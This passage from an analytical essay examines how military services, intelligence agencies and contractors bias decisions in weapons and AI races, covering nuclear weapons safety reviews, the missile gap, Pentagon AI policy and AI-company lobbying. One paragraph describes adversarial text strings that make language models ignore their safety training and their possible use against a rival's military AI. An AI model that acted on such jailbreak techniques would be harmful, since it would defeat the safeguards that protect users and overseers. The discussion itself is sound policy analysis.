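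The laboratories had their own interest in safety research, which brought them money and a reason to keep testing. Opponents of a treaty banning nuclear tests could cite unsafe warheads as an argument for more tests. Sandia's engineers were right about the hazard, but Sandia also stood to gain from convincing people of it.

### The Drell panel

Concern about the laboratories' warnings reached the public in the spring of 1990. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney defended the W88, the newest submarine warhead, as "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed", according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). In June he took SRAM-A off the bombers on alert, 16 years after specialists first raised concerns about it.

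The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists for an independent review: Sidney Drell of Stanford; Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate; and John Foster, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory. They reported in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (December 1990) that only 52 per cent of American nuclear weapons had the strong and weak links, and 25 per cent had insensitive explosive. They also quoted a presidential task group that in 1985 had found it "distressing" that the military began modifying weapons only in 1984, although engineers had identified the technical means in 1973.

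The panel's explanation focused on who reviewed the weapons. The two existing groups that examined each weapon's safety always had a chairman from the service that would use it, and most of their members reported to that service. The panel said this built career conflicts of interest into the process. A one-star rear admiral chaired a newer safety committee that included two-star officers, so he would have had to raise awkward questions with people who outranked him. The top council had two members from the Defense Department and one from the Energy Department, which designed and built the warheads. The Energy Department's seat belonged to an office that had lacked a permanent head for more than three years.

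Military requirements also shaped the safety standard. Pentagon policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so a service that sets those requirements can decide how much safety they allow.

The clearest example was Trident II, the Navy's new submarine missile. In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive for its W88 warhead so that the missile could carry eight warheads to its maximum range. Using insensitive explosive would have meant carrying seven, giving up perhaps 10 per cent of the range, or modestly reducing each warhead's power. The warheads also sat in a ring around a rocket stage whose fuel could detonate, and a safer fuel would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent. Officials judged the safety benefit minor because the Navy handles its missiles in isolated places. That argument was reasonable, but by 1990 faster computers had shown that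 some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than designers had believed.

The panel recommended "red teams" from both departments, made up of people who had not worked on the weapon under review, and a senior committee that would report directly to the two secretaries. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a weapon's supporters would have to show it was safe before anyone approved it.

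The panel's evidence is limited because no American accident had ever produced a nuclear explosion, and none had scattered plutonium since SAC stopped flying bombers with nuclear weapons on routine alert in 1968. A service could cite that record as proof that its judgement had been sound, although the panel warned against becoming complacent because of a "successful—and lucky" record.

Most of the problems disappeared, although the reformers had not won. In September 1991 President Bush took the bombers off alert and withdrew nuclear artillery shells from overseas, and the military then retired many older weapons. According to *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 paper by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, retirements had largely resolved the panel's concerns. The W88 stayed in service with its conventional explosive. The services gave up old weapons easily because the end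 of the Cold War had made them less valuable.

### When services resist autonomy

Weapons that choose targets or fly without a crew offer speed, but they also threaten people who built their careers on flying. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that which unmanned weapons the United States acquired depended on each service's identity and on influential people's beliefs about military revolutions and avoiding casualties, as well as on technology and strategic need.

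The X-47B, an experimental uncrewed Navy jet, took off from an aircraft carrier and landed on one in 2013, and refuelled in the air in 2015. Senator John McCain and others in Congress wanted its successor to be a long-range strike aircraft. In 2016 the Navy chose a tanker instead, now called the MQ-25, which will refuel crewed fighters. That choice protected the pilots' core mission, which fits a theory of service interest. It doesn't prove the theory, because the Navy also had good reasons to choose a tanker. Fighters were spending many of their flights refuelling one another, and a tanker was cheaper and easier to build.

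Defence Secretary Robert Gates made a similar complaint about the Air Force in 2008, saying that getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth". The Air Force later bought large numbers of drones, after the wars and pressure from Gates had made it hard to refuse.

In the extended RAND game, a service that dislikes autonomy has a negative k, so its resistance acts as a brake. Pilots oppose machines that replace them whether or not the machines are safe, so this brake does not reliably improve safety. The Air Force had trained pilots land its Predator drones by remote control, while the Army gave a closely related aircraft automatic landing. Many Predators crashed on landing, so the more automated system was probably safer in that case. The brake also fails where AI threatens nobody's career, as with software that sorts intelligence or recommends targets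 to a commander.

Surveys suggest that many officers are wary of AI for other reasons as well, though their wariness can slow a programme only if someone consults them. Macdonald and Schneider surveyed several hundred of the American troops who direct air strikes from the ground, and found that they preferred crewed aircraft to drones, especially with friendly soldiers close to the target. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges and found that their trust in AI-enabled weapons depended on technical performance and oversight. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed nearly a thousand trainee officers in Australia, many of whom were reluctant to serve alongside fully autonomous weapons. All three surveys predate the AI systems of 2026, and respondents to hypothetical questions face no pressure from a commander to use the system.

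### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January in a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and says "speed wins". He writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

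Hegseth does not define alignment. In AI research, it means that a system pursues the goals its makers intend, but in an office it can also mean that departments agree on a plan. Both readings favour speed over a kind of care. On the first, he is asserting the inequality at the centre of the RAND model, that the gain from accelerating exceeds the disaster cost. He applies it to military AI in general and estimates neither the gain nor the cost, although both must differ greatly between a program that schedules truck repairs and one that helps plan strikes.

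The memorandum changes each of the steps through which a preference enters a programme:

- **Requirements.** The ability to deploy a company's newest model within 30 days of its public release becomes a primary criterion for buying AI.
- **Testing.** Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any rule that Congress has not written into law.
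- **Fielding.** Seven leading projects, including one on drone swarms and one on AI agents that help manage battles, must give a first demonstration to users within six months. Officials report their progress every month.

He also gives the services a financial reason to comply. Each military department had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the leading seven, and his AI office ranks them by speed and impact. Budget officials will review exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and may adjust their funding. Future funding for AI systems will depend mainly on measures of their use and their contribution to missions. The memorandum does not require any measure of accidents or unexpected behaviour. A service that wants to protect its budget will therefore have reason to use AI widely and say little about AI failures.

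Hegseth's case has some force. Military approval for new software can take so long that a safe system is obsolete by the time it reaches soldiers, and delays in a war can lead to deaths. But he presents testing mainly as an obstacle, and testing is also how a commander finds out whether a system will save lives. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks". The Drell panel wanted a weapon's supporters to prove that it was safe, whereas under the new board, people who want a test have to explain why it should not be waived, unless the law requires the test.

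Here a civilian leader put pressure on the services, whereas in the Minuteman story the pressure moved up from the services. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* shows how quickly a service can adapt. In it, Secretary Troy Meink tells every leader to "dismantle barriers" and put AI into the hands of operators. This instruction could reflect sincere enthusiasm or a wish to protect the budget.

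### Cuts to the test office

Congress created an independent testing office in the Pentagon in 1983. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), Congress acted because of concerns that the services were not testing their weapons adequately and that it was not getting the information it needed. The testing office oversees operational testing, which checks whether a weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specification, as the watchdog group POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains. It also advises the council of senior officers that reviews requirements.

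In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office from 94 to 46 and ended its use of contractors. He said that the office's redundant functions slowed the delivery of weapons and that the change would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). He picked Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, to run the office, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Quade knew the work well, but he came from one of the services that the office is meant to check.

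Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites multiple sources who said the cut was partly due to the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's $175 billion missile defence project. Officials told CNN, in a report KVIA carried, that the office had put Golden Dome on its oversight list at the end of April, as the rules required, and that Elon Musk's government efficiency team asked for a meeting days later. The sources are anonymous, and the official explanation, that the cut saves money, is not absurd. But the claimed annual saving is less than 0.2 per cent of Golden Dome's price.

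Warren, a Democrat and a critic of the cuts, says in her *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing* that Hegseth told her on 5 August 2025 that the office's list had 251 programmes. Two days later, she says, the office's website had dropped 94 of them, or 37 per cent.

Missile defence is especially hard to test. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile shield in the 1980s because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his argument that the designers would have to guess what enemy missiles and decoys looked like, that they could not test the system under realistic conditions, and that a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. Software that learns from data has the same difficulty if the data come from peacetime.

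Independent tests matter even to a leader who wants only what is best for the country. Suppose c = 1.2, the rival is cautious, and a service promises that accelerating will raise the country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. The leader accelerates because the expected gain of 1.6 exceeds c. If the system works only half as well as promised, the chance rises to only 60 per cent, the gain is 0.8, and the country loses 0.4 overall. Her preferences are unbiased, but by relying on the service's claim she has made the same choice as a biased leader.

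### The autonomy directive and a new command

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons classed as semi-autonomous, because a person selects the targets, do not need that approval, so the definition matters to a service that wants to field a weapon quickly. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition.

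A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg also saw a new targeting doctrine, which the military approved in April without announcing it. The English version, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes the doctrine as foreseeing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a human starts the action. It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes the future.

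Hegseth has been moving control of autonomous systems away from the services that might resist them. In July 2026 he ordered a single "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by 2 December an internal memorandum had set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

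Halperin's theory suggests that such a command would change the balance of interests inside the Pentagon. Autonomy would be its essence, as bombers were SAC's, and its officers' budgets and promotions would depend on the weapons that fighter pilots have been reluctant to buy. They might also learn more about those weapons' faults than anyone else, and want them fixed so that crews will use them. But SAC's officers knew their weapons equally well, and SRAM-A still stayed on runway alert for 16 years despite its faults.

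## Intelligence agencies and estimates of the rival

Armed services argue for new weapons by pointing to what the rival is building, and intelligence agencies tell the leader what the rival is building. Race models take the leader's belief about the rival as given. In the RAND game with c = 2, a leader who cannot see the rival's choice accelerates if she believes there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the rival is racing. In a real government, analysts supply that estimate, and they work for organisations with budgets, missions and reputations to protect.

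### What a state knows about its rival

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how information about capability changes the risks that states take. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, each with a random research capability between 0 and a maximum. Safety and enmity work as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

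Unlike in that model, the better performer does not always win. If a state leads by L in performance, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−mL)),

where m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a lead counts. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning when m is 5 and a 98 per cent chance when m is 20.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors compare races in which nobody knows any capability, races in which each state knows only its own, and races in which both know both. Learning one's own capability never makes the race safer. Learning the rival's can make it safer or more dangerous, because a state that finds it is far ahead can be careful, while two states that find they are level cut corners to get ahead. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, open information is safer when m is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that.

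When the better performer is certain to win, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 gives 90 per cent. If capabilities range from 0 to 3 at the same enmity, the average chance of disaster by the paper's formulas is 27 per cent when both states know both capabilities, and 13 per cent when each knows only its own.

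Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with early research, when it is unclear which ideas will work, and high decisiveness with the final stages. Good intelligence would therefore reduce danger early in a race and could increase it near the end. They admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, and nobody has measured it for AI.

No state in the model is simply wrong about its rival, but the formulas can be used to calculate the effect of such an error. The table assumes an enmity of 0.9, m = 5, and a state that overestimates its rival's capability by 0.9.

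| State's true position | Safety level if it judges the rival correctly | Safety level if it overestimates the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 ahead | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Level | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Overestimating the rival makes both states less careful, but the mistake is far more harmful when the state that is actually ahead makes it. That state could have won with almost no risk of disaster, but instead it runs a 56 per cent risk of disaster if it wins.

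### Why an estimate may be slanted

An agency that reports a growing threat has a good case for more analysts, satellites and agents. If the agency belongs to an armed service, the report also helps that service justify its weapons. Agencies can also slant their estimates towards what the leader already believes, since a leader who dislikes their reports may stop reading them.

Honest officials can produce slanted estimates. *Hypotheses on Misperception*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes an experiment in which Dearborn and Simon gave business executives from different departments the same data about a company. When asked what would be best for the company as a whole, the executives gave answers that heavily reflected their own departments. In another experiment, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Jervis stresses that this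 does not show which group was more accurate. An officer who has spent a career watching for surprise attacks may likewise notice real dangers that others miss, but may also see some that aren't there.

Fear of blame pushes in the same direction. Suppose an analyst must report either that the rival is racing or that it isn't. If missing a real race would hurt her career nine times as much as a false alarm, she will report a race whenever she thinks the chance of one is above 10 per cent. A leader who takes the report literally will accelerate, although at c = 2 the leader should accelerate only if the chance is above 20 per cent. An analyst who has recently caused an expensive false alarm might make the opposite mistake.

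### How far a leader can correct for the slant

A leader who knows that an agency exaggerates can discount what it tells her, but the agency can anticipate the discount. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this problem with a model in which a well-informed sender advises a receiver, who then acts. Economists call such advice cheap talk, because sending a message has no direct effect on either side's payoff and the receiver cannot check whether the message is true. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

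Suppose a rival has between 0 and 400 missile launchers, with every number equally likely. The leader wants to build as many as the rival has, but her intelligence agency wants her to build 40 more. If she believed exact figures, an agency that counted 100 would report 140. If she learned to subtract 40, it would report 180, so no exact figure is credible.

A vague report can be credible. If the agency reports "few" for any number below 120 and "many" for any number above it, up to a maximum of 400, the leader builds 60 or 260, the middle of each range. An agency that wants 40 extra launchers and has counted exactly 120 wants her to build 160, which is equally far from both. With a smaller count it prefers that she build 60, and with a larger count 260, so it gains nothing by lying. If the agency wanted only 10 extra launchers, it could credibly report up to four ranges. If it wanted 100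 extra, she would learn nothing from its reports.

A leader who understands the slant is therefore not misled on average, but she loses detail, and builds 60 launchers whether the rival has 4 or 119. This result assumes that she knows how large the slant is, which a new president may not, and that the agency knows the truth and distorts it on purpose. Sincere exaggeration is easier to correct, because an analyst who believes there are 140 launchers when there are 100 will not raise the estimate when the leader starts subtracting 40.

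Another remedy is to ask two agencies with opposite interests and look for the truth between their estimates. American leaders could have done this in 1960, but the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles turned out to be lower than every forecast.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials began to fear that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Democrats campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

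In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975) describe how little the agencies knew. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of Soviet territory. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. But in August a panel of outside missile experts noticed that the Soviets had carried out only about 25 test launches, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected. The panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace.

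The agencies recorded their views in joint national estimates, and any agency that disagreed could add a footnote. The Air Force accepted that there was no crash programme, but Major General James Walsh, its intelligence chief, thought the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority and would keep building until it achieved it. The wider intelligence community thought the Soviet Union wanted a force large enough to deter or pre-empt an attack. Neither side had much evidence about Soviet intentions.

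In early 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, ordered a review after a hostile Senate hearing. The Air Force had not given the interagency committee on missiles the evidence behind its own list of suspected launch sites. The committee had to ask for a written version of a briefing the Air Force had given the heads of the other agencies. Its chairman, an Air Force colonel, reported that he had in effect served "a summons on his own career component". When analysts examined about 95 possible locations, they could confirm only one, the Soviet test range.

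Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but nobody had found signs of anything on that scale. The Air Force argued that American intelligence was missing the evidence. This could have been true, but it meant that a failure to find missiles could never count against the Air Force's view. The Army's intelligence chief objected that rejecting such negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation", according to the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

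That estimate gave three possible Soviet programmes. Dulles chose the programme with 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force the one with 700, and the Army and Navy the one with 200. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Joint Staff expected between 400 and 700. The *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum to Robert Amory, the CIA's head of analysis, give the corresponding forecasts for mid-1961.

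| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers, 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

Better evidence ended the dispute. The first successful American spy satellite returned film in August 1960, and later missions covered far more territory than the U-2 had. In October a new Soviet missile exploded at the test range, and analysts gradually worked out that the Soviets were replacing their first ICBM, the SS-6, which was too cumbersome to deploy widely. Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the CIA and the British, told them in 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax.

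The agencies' joint estimate of 21 September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force still thought the Soviets had about 50. Satellites could show what the Soviets had much better than what they intended, and the Air Force still expected the Soviets to deploy their first long-range missile while they waited for the second.

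Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the 1960 estimate "supported the short-term interests of the individual services". The Air Force made the highest forecasts, and a large Soviet force would have justified expanding its bomber and land-based missile forces. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, made the lowest. This explanation fits the Navy less well, because a Soviet force able to destroy American air bases would also have strengthened the argument for putting missiles in submarines.

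The agencies' interests explain the differences between their forecasts much better than they explain why the average forecast was too high. The CIA did not buy bombers or missiles, but its forecast for 1961 was nearly 40 times too high. All the agencies had reasoned that a country that kept testing the SS-6 would deploy it in large numbers. An impartial intelligence service would probably have made the same mistake, though perhaps a smaller one.

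Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of a state that races because it wrongly thinks it is behind. By their figures, the United States had 40 ICBMs when it discovered the error in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965, so it added more than 95 per cent of the force after the agencies had corrected the estimate. False fears helped to start the programme, but something else, perhaps including the Air Force's interest in it, kept it going.

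### One agency's project and a nation's plan

Analysts must also decide whose behaviour they are looking at. Another of Jervis's hypotheses, as summarised on adambrown.info, is that people assume the behaviour of others is more centralised and coordinated than it is. The hypothesis rests mainly on historical cases and has not been systematically tested, but there is good reason to expect it, because officials see the quarrels and accidents inside their own government and only the results of those inside another.

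Jervis gives the example of a dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s. Both governments wanted to settle it, but their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy. Each therefore thought the other was mistaking its friendly policy for a hostile one.

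Intelligence analysts can build the unitary-actor assumption into their estimates of a rival state. In an AI race, they might mistake one laboratory's ambition or one ministry's plan for a national decision to accelerate. Their leader would then respond to a decision the rival state never made, even if she made no error of her own.

### American and Chinese readings of each other

Neither the United States nor China publishes its full intelligence estimates of the other's AI programme, so a test of Jervis's hypothesis has to rely on public statements. In their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national-level strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. There is solid evidence for such a plan in a 2017 Chinese government document, which set the goal of making the country the world's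 main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

However, leading in AI is a different aim from racing to superintelligence. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services. The Chinese company most openly committed to AGI is DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, set that goal himself. When DeepSeek's R1 model startled investors in January 2025, President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. An analyst who attributes Liang's goal to the Chinese state will infer a national race to AGI that does not appear in the state's own plans.

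Americans have some reason for suspicion, because the Chinese government has more power over its companies than the American government has over American ones, and could take over a private project quickly. Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not obviously racing, but add the qualifier "at any rate in public". From outside, a secret programme would look the same as no programme. The Air Force was wrong when it relied on this possibility in 1960, but the same suspicion could be right in another case.

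A rival's AI capabilities are harder to check than its missiles. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the model running inside it. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying behind the story comes from technology companies with commercial reasons to promote it. Rendall and colleagues think some of the people who repeat it believe it and others may be inflating the threat.

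Chinese analysts could make the same mistake about American policy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The commission advises Congress and cannot commit the government, but Chinese analysts might read its report as a statement of national intent.

Chip exports are a clearer case. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it reversed the decision after Nvidia lobbied against it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August the *Financial Times* reported that some Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Lutnick's remarks made a reversal that owed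 something to one company's sales look like a plan to make China dependent. Chinese officials may not have been misled, though, since they already wanted to promote domestic chips and his remarks gave them a convenient reason.

American estimates that China is racing can be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. In the RAND game with c = 2, Beijing would accelerate once it put the chance that Washington is racing at a little over 20 per cent. American analysts would then have accurate evidence of a Chinese race that their own estimates had helped to start.

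### Exploiting a flaw or fixing it

Intelligence agencies also use AI. A system that finds flaws in software helps an agency break into foreign networks and helps companies at home repair their own. The agency often has to choose between reporting a flaw to the software's maker, which gives everyone the repair, including foreign targets, and keeping it secret, which leaves its own country's hospitals and banks exposed.

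Suppose leaving a flaw unrepaired would bring the country intelligence worth 3 and expose it to an expected loss of 5. The country would be better off repairing it. But an agency that gets full credit for the intelligence and bears only a fifth of the loss would compare 3 with 1 and keep the flaw.

The American government's main safeguard is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that discovers a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board that includes the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments as well as the CIA and the Defense Department. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. Every year, it reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign communications and also protects American ones, runs the board's secretariat.

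Other departments therefore have a vote, which the officials reviewing nuclear weapons in 1990 mostly lacked. They still depend on the agency that found the flaw to tell them how valuable it is, so Sobel and Crawford's problem applies here too. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that percentage does not measure how dangerous the others were.

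According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used a tool known as EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The NSA could reasonably say that the tool had produced valuable intelligence, but outsiders cannot weigh that intelligence against the damage.

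AI could make it less worthwhile for a country to keep software flaws secret. A 2017 RAND study found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a stock of secret flaws each year, which implies a 25 per cent chance that any one flaw would be found and disclosed within five years. If rival agencies with similar AI tools raised the yearly rate to 23 per cent, the five-year chance would be 73 per cent. An intelligence agency might respond by disclosing more flaws, or by using each one sooner, before somebody else found it.

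The process is poorly suited to flaws in AI models themselves. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of text designed to make openly available models ignore their safety training also worked on several commercial ones. An agency could use a similar trick to manipulate a rival's military AI, but its own country's systems could be open to the same attack. The maker often has no simple fix, and publishing the trick for researchers to study would make it available to everyone. An agency therefore has a reasonable argument for secrecy, but keeping the trick secret would also slow safety research that the whole country needs.

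Spying also affects estimates of a rival. An agency that has broken into a foreign laboratory has better evidence than satellites could provide, but it loses this source if someone fixes the security flaw it used. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, better evidence reduces the danger while a race is still open and can increase it when the race is nearly over, so the value of this spying to the country depends on the stage of the race, while its value to the agency does not.

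Secret operations can also mislead analysts on the same side who don't know about them. Jervis cites an observation by Roger Hilsman, a former State Department official, that people who knew about the American flights testing Soviet air defences in the 1950s found it easier to understand some of what the Soviets said and did. Similarly, an analyst who hasn't been told that another agency has broken into a Chinese laboratory might mistake the laboratory's sudden secrecy for the start of a crash programme.

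## Defence contractors and AI companies

Armed services and intelligence agencies buy much of their technology from private companies. The state is a customer of these companies and has a principal-agent problem with them, but race models treat them as part of the state. A government can count the drones a contractor delivers and measure how far they fly much more easily than it can find out how carefully the contractor tested them.

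### Who pays for an accident

Suppose a contractor can either deliver a new system now or test it for another three months. The tests would cut the chance of an accident from 8 to 2 per cent. An accident would do 1,000 units of damage, so the tests would prevent 60 units on average. The state would lose 30 units because its forces would have to do without the system during the delay, so it should want the tests.

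The contractor would also lose 30 by testing, because the state would pay it later. If it bears a share s of the damage from an accident, testing saves it 60 × s, so it tests only if s is at least one half. A contractor that expects to pay a quarter of the damage would save 15 and lose 30, so it delivers at once. Its bias ratio is 4, and any ratio above 2 leads to the same choice.

The national calculation leaves out the contractor's loss of 30, on the assumption that the state saves the same amount by paying late. If the delay also destroyed something worth 30 to the country, such as a skilled team that broke up while it waited, testing would only break even.

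Few contractors would pay for half of a large accident. A company worth 200 can pay at most 200, a fifth of the damage in the example. American law can reduce a contractor's share to nothing. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. The last condition encourages contractors to share what they know, but a contractor that skips a test doesn't have to report the dangers the test would have found.

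The state could pay for the three months of testing instead, but it would be buying work that it cannot easily inspect. In 1984 the chipmaker National Semiconductor pleaded guilty to falsifying records of tests it had skipped on chips for the American military, and paid $1.75 million.

### Profits that come with production

William Rogerson, an economist at Northwestern University, explained in articles from 1989 and 1994 how the Pentagon rewards innovation. A government can't easily write a contract for a good idea, because neither side can specify it in advance. It therefore lets the company that wins a design competition earn more than its costs on the production contract that follows. In the 1989 article, Rogerson estimated the size of these prizes from how share prices moved when the Pentagon announced the winners of 12 aerospace programmes.

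Rogerson's argument about innovation also has consequences for safety. Companies compete on features that the buyer can compare before production begins, such as range and speed, but a safety margin that might matter once in 20 years is hard to compare. Profits start only with production, so every month of testing delays them, and a bad result could cancel them. These profits, like a military service's budget, count as part of the private gain, k.

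The leading AI companies fit this account only partly. They sell mainly to businesses and consumers, so they depend much less on any one government contract than a missile manufacturer does. They compete mainly for leadership of a commercial market, which they can lose to another American company as easily as to a Chinese one.

### Selling the race to Washington

Suppliers can also influence how much a government wants to hurry. A leader's decision can depend on whether she thinks the rival is racing, and some of the people advising her on that question work for companies that would profit from acceleration. Such a company would say the rival was racing regardless of what it knew, so by Crawford and Sobel's reasoning its word alone should not change her mind. It might still persuade her with evidence, because AI companies know more than most officials about how close Chinese models are to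 their own.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied this lobbying in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026). They followed the story of a race with China from 2017 onwards through advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress, and compared it with the contracts, rules and appointments that companies sought or obtained. They found that companies used the story to argue for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. Lu presents much of this research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and the table gives some of that article's examples.

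| Company | Its claim | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | China was spending three times more than the United States on AI | Faster military use of AI |
| Palantir | Either America or its adversaries will own AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
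| Anthropic | China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |

Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions from the same race, and each conclusion suited the company's business. Nvidia sells the chips, while Anthropic competes with companies that would have fewer of them. The Biden administration's policy was closer to Anthropic's view, and the Trump administration's is closer to Nvidia's. The effect of talk of a race on policy therefore depends on which companies the government listens to.

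The *New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August 2026 called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

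Lu's article does not show how much the lobbying changed policy. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022, but officials could have worried about China's 2017 AI plan without any lobbying. Lu accepts that some people who tell the race story believe it. She also discloses that *Transformer*'s main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and has funded RAND, which she thinks helped shape Biden's policy.

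The evidence that the story exaggerates China's efforts is stronger. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI, and Lu finds no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would need. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that does aim for AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

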